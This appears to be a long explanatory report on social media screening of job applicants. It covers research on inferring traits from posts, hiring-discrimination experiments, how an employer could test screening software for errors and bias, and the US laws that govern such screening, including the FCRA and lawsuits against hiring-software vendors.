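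Some papers report much higher figures. *From Post To Personality* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% to 95% accuracy on the four dimensions of the Myers-Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. The data came from 8,675 users of PersonalityCafe, a forum where people discuss their personality types, so the posts probably contain unusually strong clues. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 81% to 90%. Some types were also much more common than others, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The study didn't measure anything about the users' jobs.

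### One post or a lasting trait

A person may write very differently in different places. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people, with each person's posts coming from three different communities. They used software to score every post on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Stable differences between people accounted for only 26% to 28% of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between posts by the same person.

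Harry and colleagues attribute this mostly to context, since people write differently when asking for financial advice than when in despair. Some of it is probably measurement error. They scored each post with two methods, whose scores on the same scale had an average correlation of only .06. Whatever the cause, a single post gives an employer a poor guide to a lasting trait.

Averaging many posts gives a more stable measure than a single post does. If 27% of the variation in single posts is stable, the average of 20 posts would be about 88% stable, under the usual assumption that the other differences are independent. The average could still measure the wrong thing, such as how much someone enjoys arguing about football. A screening report loses the benefit of averaging because it shows only the four most alarming of Denise's 2,000 posts and leaves out the rest, which would show how typical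 those four are.

Even a good estimate of a trait can be a poor predictor of job performance. Suppose self-reported conscientiousness correlates at .2 with job performance, and a model's estimate from posts correlates at .26 with those self-reports. If the posts contain no other useful information about performance, the model's estimate would correlate at about .05 with it (.26 × .2). The estimate would place 52% of people in the correct half for performance, compared with 50% by chance.

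A vendor could train a model directly on who succeeded in a job, without estimating personality first. Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* argues that such models could find useful patterns that nobody would expect, like the link between commuting distance and who will quit. This is possible, but the article offers no results for posts. It also warns that a model trained on past hires can learn past bias, as Amazon's abandoned recruiting software did when it favored men.

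### What employers do with religion, origin and politics

In a field experiment, *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2020) sent applications from invented candidates to more than 4,000 American employers. The candidates' religion or sexual orientation appeared only on their social media profiles, so employers had to look up the candidates to learn it. A gay candidate received about as many interview invitations as a straight one. A Muslim candidate's rate was 13% lower than a Christian candidate's. This difference was not statistically significant nationally, but the preference for the Christian candidate was significant in Republican areas.

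Only a minority of the employers seem to have looked the candidates up. The average includes the many who never saw the profiles, so it understates how strongly the others reacted.

Manant, Pajak and Soulié (2019), in *Can Social Media Lead to Labor Market Discrimination?*, sent more than 800 applications in France from two candidates whose apparent origins differed only on their Facebook profiles. At first, the candidate who seemed to have North African roots received clearly fewer replies. The gap faded after Facebook changed its layout and made the sign of origin harder to find, which suggests that recruiters had only glanced at the profiles. Screening software collects everything, including details that are hard to find, so the applicant's protection depends on how well the screening firm removes such information from the report.

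Politics can count against applicants too. For *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2015) sent 1,200 résumés in response to job advertisements in one very conservative and one very liberal American county. Some of the résumés mentioned work for a political party. Applicants from the locally unpopular party received fewer replies than applicants with no listed party, while those from the popular party gained no significant advantage. Employers can often find the same information online, since about a quarter of the pages that Zhang and colleagues examined revealed a party or political views. A screening report that flags politics would show this information to managers who might never have looked for it.

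### How people treat a machine's flag

Vendors often say that a person makes the final decision. This protects applicants only if that person is willing and able to overrule the software. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of different races equally often. When the AI strongly favored one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

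Better software can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés to assess with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort and followed its advice more readily. If a screening firm halves its wrong flags, its customers may therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain.

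Both experiments used résumés, and people might rely on the software more or less when it screens posts. A manager can see that Denise's printer joke is a joke, but the report labels it "threat" before the manager reads it. The manager also has an incentive to reject her. If the manager hires Denise and she later attacks someone, the company has a document showing that it ignored a warning, but if the manager rejects her, nobody will find out that the warning was wrong.

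Human review also can't fix a category that doesn't predict conduct at work. A careful reviewer can confirm that a beer-garden photograph shows beer, but not that it predicts how the person will behave on the job. Many countries require some employers to show that a selection test is related to the job, and a reviewer's approval of the report isn't evidence of that.

### When employers share the same software

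Suppose Denise applies to ten employers, and any screening has a 10% chance of flagging her printer joke as a threat. If the employers use ten different systems whose errors are independent, she has a 65% chance of at least one wrong flag, but almost no chance of ten. If all ten use the same system and it gives the same answer every time, she has a 90% chance of no flags and a 10% chance of being flagged by every employer. She can expect one wrong flag on average in both cases, but losing all ten applications could keep her out of her profession, which is more serious than the nuisance of losing one.

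Employers may use the same software without knowing it. Background-check companies such as Asurint include Fama's findings in their own reports, and different screening firms may build their products on the same language model.

Choosing different models may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so better models could make this problem worse.

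Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real résumés for real job descriptions and simulated a market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the employers had used one model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants. Some rejections may have been deserved, since the simulation didn't account for how well each applicant actually fit the job.

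A second simulation in the same paper showed a benefit of shared models. Each employer had one job to fill, and each applicant could take only one. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the top applicants had several offers to choose from. Once the top applicants had chosen, employers with unfilled jobs moved down the list, so applicants with low scores could still find work.

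This is less reassuring for applicants whose posts are flagged than for those with mediocre résumés. An employer will eventually consider a mediocre candidate, but it may refuse to hire anyone flagged for threats, however long the job stays open. Kim and colleagues didn't test posts, so it isn't known how often different screening products misread the same joke.

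## Testing a screening system

A test can show how well software applies an employer's rules, but not whether those rules are sensible. An employer therefore needs to decide what it wants from screening before it tests a product.

### What to decide before the test

An employer first has to decide whether to screen at all. Nobody has shown that flagged posts predict misconduct at work, and any wrong flag can lead to someone losing a job. But a public threat may be the only warning an employer gets. Fisher Phillips advises employers to write down specific, job-related reasons before they start screening and to avoid vague ones such as "culture fit". An employer that can't name the conduct it fears probably shouldn't screen. If it doesn't screen, it should also forbid managers to look candidates up themselves, since those informal searches have the fewest safeguards.

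Screening is easier to justify when it is limited to jobs where one incident could do grave harm, such as work with children or weapons. But screening for every job treats people alike, and harassment can happen in any workplace. Either way, the employer should treat all applicants for the same job consistently. SHRM warned in a 2018 article that ad hoc searches without a written policy can lead to discrimination claims. In the same article, Les Rosen, the founder of a background-check firm, recommends screening only after a conditional job offer. This greatly reduces the number of errors. If 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs and the software wrongly flags 10% of harmless people, screening all the applicants wrongly flags about 100 people, while screening only those with offers wrongly flags about five.

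Screening for more categories catches more conduct that might embarrass the employer, but each category adds errors. If each one wrongly flags 2% of harmless people and the errors are independent, three categories together wrongly flag about 6%, and Ferretly's 13 categories about 23%. A short list, such as threats and harassment of identifiable people, is also easier to connect to the job.

Looking further back can show whether someone has harassed people repeatedly, but people change, and a longer history contains more posts to misread. If Denise posted her 2,000 items evenly over eleven years, a three-year limit would leave about 545 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per item, her chance of at least one wrong flag would fall from 86% to 42%. An employer could also set different limits for different categories, such as one year for insults and seven for threats.

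Guidance on criminal records offers a useful comparison. In 2012, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, advised employers either to validate an exclusion for the job in question or to use a targeted screen that considered the offense, how long ago it happened and the nature of the job. The EEOC voted to withdraw this guidance in October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An employer can still sensibly weigh the same three things when deciding which posts matter.

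The employer also has to choose who reviews the flags. The hiring manager knows the job best and may recognize a nurse's dark humor as normal on a hospital ward. But a manager who reads the posts may also learn that the applicant is pregnant or religious. Fisher Phillips therefore suggests a reviewer outside the hiring chain, at a screening firm or in the employer's compliance staff. That reviewer can ask the manager what the job involves without passing on the posts.

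Fisher Phillips would also give decision-makers only job-relevant information instead of raw posts. This hides more of the applicant's private life, but a manager who reads only "one threat" can't tell that Denise was talking about a printer. A reasonable compromise is to show the manager the flagged post and enough of the conversation to understand it.

Deleting screening records early limits the damage if someone steals them and prevents an old flag from affecting a person's next application. However, the employer may need the records to answer a discrimination claim or check whether its flags predicted anything. Fisher Phillips recommends deleting or anonymizing the data after the hiring decision unless the employer has a legitimate reason to keep it. To test the system later, the employer could keep each flag's category, the reviewer's decision and the outcome, without the posts or the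 person's name.

### Building the test

The sample should come from people like those the employer will screen, with similar jobs, ages, languages and posting habits. A bank that hires call-center staff learns little from a test on programmers' posts. Paid volunteers can list all their accounts, so the employer can also test account matching. Some of the volunteers should have no hidden account. But volunteers may have cleaner posting histories than applicants, so they are a poor source of real threats.

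The employer should set its pass marks before seeing any results. The US Department of Homeland Security didn't do this when it tested social media screening on visa and immigration applicants. Its inspector general audited the trials in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor to Ensure Scalability* (2017). According to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2017), one trial had a low "match confidence", but the department didn't know what level would count as success. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the department also hadn't tracked whether officers linked accounts to the right applicants, or determined whether the posts justified refusing entry.

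At least three people should label each post independently, using the employer's written rule. Some of them should know the dialects and communities in the sample. The employer should keep the posts the labelers disagree on, which may include the printer joke, and report the results for those posts separately. If the system flags a post like these, a person should review the flag.

A random sample will contain few hard cases, so the employer has to add quotations, irony, posts in dialect, and political posts from opposing sides. Pairs of posts work well because the right answer is clear. If one post uses an insult to attack someone and the other quotes it to complain, the software should flag only the attack. If two posts differ only in the political party they mention, both should get the same result. Speakers of a dialect should write the dialect versions, since mechanical rewriting can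 exaggerate the dialect's features.

Castleman and colleagues used pairs to test résumé screening, and some of their precautions would also suit tests with posts. They checked 80 of their machine-written pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. They tried three wordings of the instructions to see whether the phrasing affected the results. They also let the models decline to choose, which the models did not reliably do when two candidates were equally qualified. A test with posts could likewise allow "unclear" as an answer and check whether the software gives it for posts on which annotators disagree.

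Pairs also make a political slant easier to detect. Suppose the software treats the two posts differently in 20 of 200 pairs, and 15 of those 20 differences go against the same party. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

The employer should repeat the test whenever it changes its rule or the vendor changes its model. Each repeat should include some new posts, in case the vendor has adjusted the product to the old ones.

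### How many posts and people

A test that finds no errors may still be too small to show that a system's error rate is low. Software that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts would flag none of 300 harmless posts about 5% of the time (0.99^300). An error-free result on 300 harmless posts therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of posts.

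| What the employer wants to show | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of harmless posts wrongly flagged | 300 harmless posts, no errors |
| Fewer than 0.1% | 3,000 harmless posts, no errors |
| Fewer than 0.01% | 30,000 harmless posts, no errors |
| Fewer than 1% of harmless people wrongly flagged | 300 people with harmless histories, no errors |
| Recall near 90%, give or take about 6 points | 100 true cases in the category |
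| One group wrongly flagged twice as often as another (10% of people against 5%) | About 435 harmless people in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting it |

One wrong flag raises the number of posts needed for the 1% claim from 300 to about 475, and two raise it to about 630. The employer has to set the sample size in advance, because a tester who keeps adding posts until the product passes will eventually pass some bad products.

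The employer can run the software on all 30,000 posts and have annotators label only the flagged ones, since an unflagged post can't be a wrong flag. Errors cluster by person, so 30 posts from each of 1,000 people are much better evidence than 2,000 posts from each of 15.

Measuring how often a system wrongly flags people requires their complete posting histories, because a person's chance of a wrong flag depends on how much they have posted. A vendor's per-post results therefore can't replace this part of the test. At Ferretly's starting price of $29 per person, screening 300 volunteers would cost $8,700. If the software wrongly flagged 30 of them, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 14%.

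Measuring recall requires a different sample. If 2% of people have posted something that belongs in the employer's categories, the employer would have to search about 5,000 randomly chosen histories to find 100 such people, and more to find 100 for a single category. It will have to collect true cases another way. It then has to calculate precision from recall, the false positive rate and an estimate of the real base rate, instead of measuring it directly in the test.

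### The four-fifths rule

American employers usually test for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The employer divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The ratio is 0.5, which is below 0.8.

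The four-fifths rule works badly for social media screening because nearly everyone passes. If 95% of one group and 85% of another pass, the ratio is 0.89 and the system satisfies the rule, although it flags 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. The lower pass rate would have to fall below 76% before the ratio dropped under 0.8. If 6.45% of applicants had a flag, as in Fama's figures for 2025, and an employer rejected all of them, the employer could comply with the rule even if every flag went to a group that made up a third of the applicants. About 81% of that group would pass, compared with 100% of everyone else.

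The agencies knew about this problem. In another of the EEOC's examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded and the sample is large. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), smaller differences can count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms". *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes researchers who treat the ratio as the legal test.

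An employer should therefore compare flag rates as well as pass rates, and check whether chance could explain the gap. Flag rates of 5% and 15% could easily differ by chance if each group has 40 people (two flagged against six), but almost certainly not if each has 400 (20 against 60). Small numbers can also make a fair procedure fail the four-fifths rule. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women, the women's hiring rate is 67% of the men's, but the EEOC considers four hires too few to support a conclusion.

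Combining results can hide a problem. The EEOC first examines the whole hiring process for a job, and usually examines a single step only if the whole process shows adverse impact. A screening that flags one group too often could therefore escape notice if the interviews favored that group. Vendors' totals across many employers are even less informative. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that every racial group's ratio was above 0.8 when all positions were combined, but argues that a vendor's results need checking for each position separately. A tester should check the screening step on its own for each position.

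The ratio also doesn't measure whether the flags are correct. Two groups can pass at the same rate because the software wrongly flags harmless people in one and misses threats in the other. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents the four-fifths ratio alongside a comparison of how often qualified people in each group pass. In social media screening, the equivalent is the share of people with harmless histories in each group who pass. Vendors focus closely on the four-fifths rule, according to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), so a good ratio may mean only that the vendor designed its product to meet the rule.

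The guidelines behind the rule may soon be rescinded. The Justice Department called them unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that they push employers to make decisions based on race. The department also presumes that background checks are job-related. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), but it had apparently not published a final rule by early December. Workers could still sue after a rescission because Congress wrote the law on adverse impact into the Civil Rights Act.

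An employer that finds a gap should look for its cause, such as a category that includes friendly uses of slurs, and correct the rule for everyone. Setting a more lenient cutoff for one race would itself expose the employer to a discrimination claim.

### What each safeguard repairs

| Safeguard | What it repairs | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Managers learning an applicant's religion, race or health from the report | Flags caused by dialect, and posts from a stranger's account |
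| Human review | Obvious misreadings, such as a joke flagged as a threat | Threats the software missed, and categories that don't predict conduct |
| Showing the person the flagged posts first | Wrong accounts, and context that only the writer knows | Missed threats, and an employer that doesn't believe the explanation |
| Time limits | Outdated posts, and some of the wrong flags on long histories | The error rate per post, and differences between groups |

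Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Redaction may remove the detail a reviewer needs to recognize that a slur was friendly, so the reviewer should see the post before anyone redacts it.

Showing people their flagged posts is the only one of these safeguards that uses what the applicant knows. Denise's bank has to send her a copy of the report before it turns her down, but by then the manager has already read the word "threat". The screening firm could show her the flagged posts before it sends the report to the bank. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 16 correct flags and 10 wrong ones remained after review. If eight of the ten wrongly flagged people cleared themselves before the employer saw anything, the employer would receive 18 names, 16 of them correct. Precision would rise from 62% to 89%, although the four missed cases would remain.

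This takes a few days, and some people will lie or delete the post, so the firm needs to save a copy. Applicants will also find it hard to prove that an account belongs to someone else, so the firm should have to show why it thinks the account is theirs, and disregard the account if the evidence is weak.

### Alternatives to screening

References come from people who have seen the applicant at work. An employer can ask a former manager whether the applicant harassed or threatened colleagues, and the answer is more direct evidence than any inference from posts. But applicants choose their referees, and many former employers confirm only employment dates and job titles because they fear a lawsuit.

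In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. Research has generally found that this predicts job performance better than an unstructured conversation. The bank could ask Denise how she would handle a customer who shouted at her. Her answer would be more useful than her opinion of the printer, though an interview will rarely reveal that a candidate has threatened strangers online.

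An employer can also wait for a complaint and then look only at the posts in question. Flags on these posts are far more reliable because the base rate is higher. If half of all complaints are justified, the low-cutoff software from the earlier example has a precision of 90% instead of 15.5%. With so few posts to read, the employer may not need software.

If an employer relies on complaints, someone may already have been harmed by the time one arrives. Complaints can also come from people who dislike a worker's opinions and want the worker fired. The employer should therefore check that the worker wrote the post, ask for an explanation and consider whether the post has anything to do with the job. It should not search the rest of the worker's history for further reasons to act.

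## Laws on how screening may be done

US federal law requires employers to show applicants their flagged posts before rejecting them, but only when an outside firm prepared the report. Doing so is sensible for any employer, but those that do their own searches have far fewer legal duties. European data protection law covers both kinds of search and limits what either may collect. These rules govern how employers may search, not whether they may lawfully reject or fire someone over a post.

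### One applicant under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, covers much more than credit. Companies at the time already sold files on people's private lives. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026), a lawsuit against the hiring-software company Eightfold, cites a senator's account of one company that kept files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, adultery and "general reputation, habits and morals", and the information came largely from conversations with neighbors.

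Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer report is information about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies for decisions such as hiring. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, usually for a fee. Mithal (2011), an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to the lawyer for the screening firm Social Intelligence that the firm was such an agency and had the same duties when its information came from social networking sites. The FTC closed its investigation without taking action but said this didn't mean the firm had complied with the law.

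Before the bank orders a report on Denise, it must notify her of it in a document that contains nothing else and get her written consent. The bank must also certify to the screening firm that it has done this and won't use the report to discriminate illegally. If Denise refuses, the bank can generally turn her down.

The screening firm has to follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible. A firm that follows such procedures can make a mistake without breaking the law. No court seems to have decided whether a 70% cutoff for account matching is reasonable.

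In the best-known case on wrong matches, TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared customers' names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and marked thousands of innocent people as possible matches. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that, of the 8,185 people in the class, only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages in federal court for the inaccurate marks. If the screening firm attaches a stranger's account to Denise's file but never sends the report, she may therefore be unable to claim damages in federal court.

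The Act also bars firms from reporting most negative information that is more than seven years old, unless the job is expected to pay at least $75,000. If the customer-service job pays less, the firm could collect all eleven years of Denise's posts but could not report a bad one from the first four. If she posted her 2,000 items evenly over that time, about 1,270 would be recent enough to report. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per item, her chance of at least one wrong flag in the report would fall from 86% to 72%.

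Before the bank rejects Denise because of the report, it has to send her a copy and a summary of her rights. The Act sets no exact waiting period, though many employers allow five business days. If the bank then rejects her, it has to notify her again, name the screening firm, explain that the firm didn't make the decision, and tell her how to get another free copy and dispute errors. The firm generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. But the Act doesn't require the bank to keep the job open in the meantime.

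This procedure works better for a stranger's account than for the printer joke. The firm can delete the account from its report, but it quoted the joke correctly. Many courts treat seriously misleading information as inaccurate, so Denise could argue that the label "threat" misleads the bank. The firm could answer that the bank can read the post and judge for itself.

Applicants can sue for violations. Damages range from $100 to $1,000 per willful violation, according to National Law Review, so a firm that willfully skipped a step for 10,000 people could owe $1 million to $10 million. Federal agencies and states can also enforce the Act. In 2012 the data broker Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without ensuring that the profiles were accurate or that buyers would use them lawfully. The FTC described this as its first case about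 selling social media data for employment screening. The following year, FTC staff posed as customers of another broker, then warned it that it might be illegally selling information for employment purposes (FTC 2013).

These companies had not set themselves up to follow the Act, but Fama and Ferretly are on the federal list of reporting companies. No federal agency seems to have penalized a firm for misreading a post.

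### When the employer asks a chatbot

Suppose the bank's manager, instead of using the screening firm, asks a general chatbot with web search to find Denise's accounts and summarize anything worrying. The Act probably doesn't apply, even though the answer may look much like a purchased report. The employer isn't supplying a report to anyone else. The chatbot's maker takes a fee and assembles information about people, but it would be a consumer reporting agency only if it also did this regularly for the purpose of supplying consumer reports. That is hard to show for a product that people use for many other purposes.

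| Protection under the Act | Report from a screening firm | Employer's own search with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the search | Yes | Probably not |
| Written permission | Yes | Probably not |
| Procedures to ensure accuracy | Yes | Probably not |
| Copy before rejection | Yes | Probably not |
| Right to dispute errors | Yes | Probably not |

The legal position could change if the maker advertised its chatbot for vetting applicants, as Spokeo did with its profiles. A disclaimer forbidding that use might not help a company that promotes it elsewhere.

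The gap encourages employers to use the less careful method. A chatbot costs less than a screening firm and involves less paperwork, but it may write a fluent description of a different Denise Hartley, which Denise never sees. An employer that uses a chatbot can voluntarily give her the notice and copy that would be required if it had hired a screening firm. Laws against discrimination apply whether the employer uses a chatbot or a screening firm, and some states require notice when an employer uses AI.

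### The withdrawn federal guidance

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-06* (2024), the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, said that employers must follow the Act when they use outside dossiers and algorithmic scores about workers. According to passages that Kistler and Bhaumik quote, the developer of a scoring tool could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from other customers or public sources to produce the scores, or if it collected people's data to train the scoring software.

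The circular appeared in the Federal Register on November 12, 2024. The CFPB (2025) withdrew it on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, these included a 2021 opinion that matching people by name alone was too careless to satisfy the Act. The bureau also abandoned a proposed rule on data brokers in *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices* (2025).

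In *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis welcomed the change. It argues that the bureau had tried unilaterally to overturn 2011 FTC guidance by extending the Act to companies that sell workplace tracking technology and AI scores. The FTC had treated a company that only sells software for processing credit reports as outside the Act. But as NCLC, a consumer law group, points out, the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. It withdrew them mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and it left open whether to reinstate some.

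The circular only interpreted the Act, so withdrawing it did not change the Act itself. A court can still reach the same conclusion, but applicants can no longer cite the circular as the regulator's current view.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two job applicants in California, sued Eightfold on January 20, 2026. Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they fit a job, and its customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that the software draws on social media profiles, location data and online tracking, and that employers often reject low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications. They argue that each score is a consumer report, so Eightfold should have let applicants see and correct it. They also rely on a similar California law, which is stricter in some respects.

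Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the applicants have to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without the required steps, one of which is getting proper certifications from employers. They don't have to prove that the scores are biased or wrong.

Eightfold denies the allegations. Its spokesperson told Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, that it uses data from candidates and customers, and said, "We do not scrape social media and the like". According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company's legal argument is that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. The source of the data matters to both arguments, because software that compares a résumé with a job description resembles an employer's own filing system but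 looks much more like a dossier if it adds facts from elsewhere.

Eightfold moved the case to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard its request for dismissal on August 4. She had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green published *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) around the start of September, and apparently still hadn't by early December.

The result of the lawsuit may matter less to firms like Fama than to makers of general hiring software. A company that gathers posts from the internet and sells reports on applicants fits the Act's definition fairly easily, and the FTC said so 15 years ago. If Kistler and Bhaumik win, the same duties could apply to many more products. The chatbot gap might remain even then, because a general chatbot isn't designed to score applicants for employers.

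TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that courts shouldn't stretch a decades-old law to cover AI developers, and that legislators should write new rules instead. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University, told Kulp that a win for the plaintiffs could make companies more open about their data, but that such an old law probably wouldn't provide enough transparency to ensure fairness. Both objections have some force, but new legislation could take years, and applicants have the same need to correct a false report whether a clerk or a model wrote it.

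### Discrimination law

Federal law forbids most employers to reject applicants because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, disability or age (40 and over), however the employer learned of the trait. Reading a post that reveals an applicant's religion isn't illegal in itself, but it makes the employer's later claim that religion played no part in the decision harder to believe.

The University of Kentucky was considering the astronomer Martin Gaskell to run an observatory when members of the search committee found his writing about religion and science through an ordinary web search. Gaskell sued after the university chose someone else, and in 2011 the university paid him $125,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

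Federal law bars employers from searching for some kinds of information about applicants. Rules on genetic discrimination treat an internet search that is likely to reveal an applicant's genetic information, including family medical history, as a forbidden request for it. An employer that has a model summarize everything about an applicant's family could break this rule, for example if the applicant's mother has breast cancer. Federal disability law also generally bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer.

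Applicants can also claim adverse impact even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The employer then has to show that the procedure is job-related and necessary, which is hard when it screens for a category that has never predicted anything at work. The EEOC and individuals can enforce these laws, although the federal government is retreating from adverse impact cases.

The most important current case is against Workday, a large maker of human resources software. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal court in California let him sue Workday as an agent of those employers, although Workday hadn't decided whom to hire. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on June 22, 2026, the court also let applicants for jobs outside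 California bring claims under that state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Fama is based in Los Angeles, so the same reasoning could apply to it.

Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, writes that the court's theory of vendor responsibility covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. In social media screening, this could make the vendor responsible for a model that misreads dialect, and the employer responsible for adding "politics" as a category. Responsibility will be harder to assign when an employer writes a vague rule and the vendor's model interprets it.

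The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. It will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a full class action. According to Epstein Becker Green, the court ruled in May 2026 that some bias tests prepared at a lawyer's direction may stay secret, but the facts about how the tools performed may not. Applicants may therefore have to repeat tests whose results the vendor already knows.

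### Passwords and private accounts

In 2012 Maryland became the first state to ban employers from demanding passwords to personal accounts. Its prison service had asked an officer, Robert Collins, for his Facebook password when he interviewed to return to work. More than 20 other states have since passed similar laws. Many also bar employers from requiring applicants to log in while a manager watches or to accept a friend request.

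The laws often have exceptions, such as for investigating misconduct. Some let workers sue, while others leave enforcement to a state labor agency. The laws don't prevent an employer from searching public posts, so they protect Denise's private messages but not her public Instagram photographs. They also don't stop a Facebook friend from sending the bank a screenshot.

Federal law can protect private accounts too. In a New Jersey case, restaurant managers used an employee's password to read a private Myspace group in which staff complained about work. The employee said she felt she couldn't refuse. In 2009 a jury found that the managers had broken federal and state laws on access to stored communications.

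### State and city rules on AI in hiring

The main state and city rules stand as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | In force | Main duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, with enforcement since July 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, public summary, and notice 10 business days before use | City consumer and worker protection department |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Since January 1, 2026 | Notice of AI use, and no discrimination through AI | State human rights department, and workers |
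| California civil rights rules | Since October 1, 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated systems | State civil rights department, and workers |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | From January 1, 2027 | Notice, and an opt-out unless an exception applies | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | From January 1, 2027 | Notice beforehand and disclosure after a decision | State attorney general |

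New York City's law covers software that uses AI or similar methods to produce a "score, classification, or recommendation" that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. A flag for threats is a classification, but under the city's rules the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. The law would probably cover an employer that rejects everyone with a flag, but probably not one that reads the posts and weighs them with an interview. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors found the city's enforcement of the law ineffective.

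In Illinois, an employer must notify applicants and employees when it uses AI in decisions about hiring, discipline or dismissal. This would probably cover a manager who screens people with a chatbot, since the duty applies even if the employer doesn't buy a report. In May 2026 the state proposed rules on what the notice must contain, including the product's name and the kinds of personal data it collects, but it withdrew them on June 2. The law firm Epstein Becker Green still recommends them as the best available guide. A separate Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before scanning someone's face, which could limit the use of facial recognition to find an applicant's accounts.

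California's civil rights rules allow courts and agencies to consider whether an employer tested its automated system for bias. They also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years.

California's new privacy rules may protect applicants less than they seem to. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, so an employer with a genuine human reviewer can avoid them. The state's privacy law also generally excludes information that people have made public themselves, which is most of what a screening firm collects.

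California's legislature has also passed SB 947, according to an August 31 announcement, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026). The bill would ban employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and from using such systems to predict workers' behavior. The second ban could affect continuous monitoring intended to spot future misconduct. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier version in 2025, had until September 30 to sign or veto the bill, so employers should check the outcome before monitoring staff in California.

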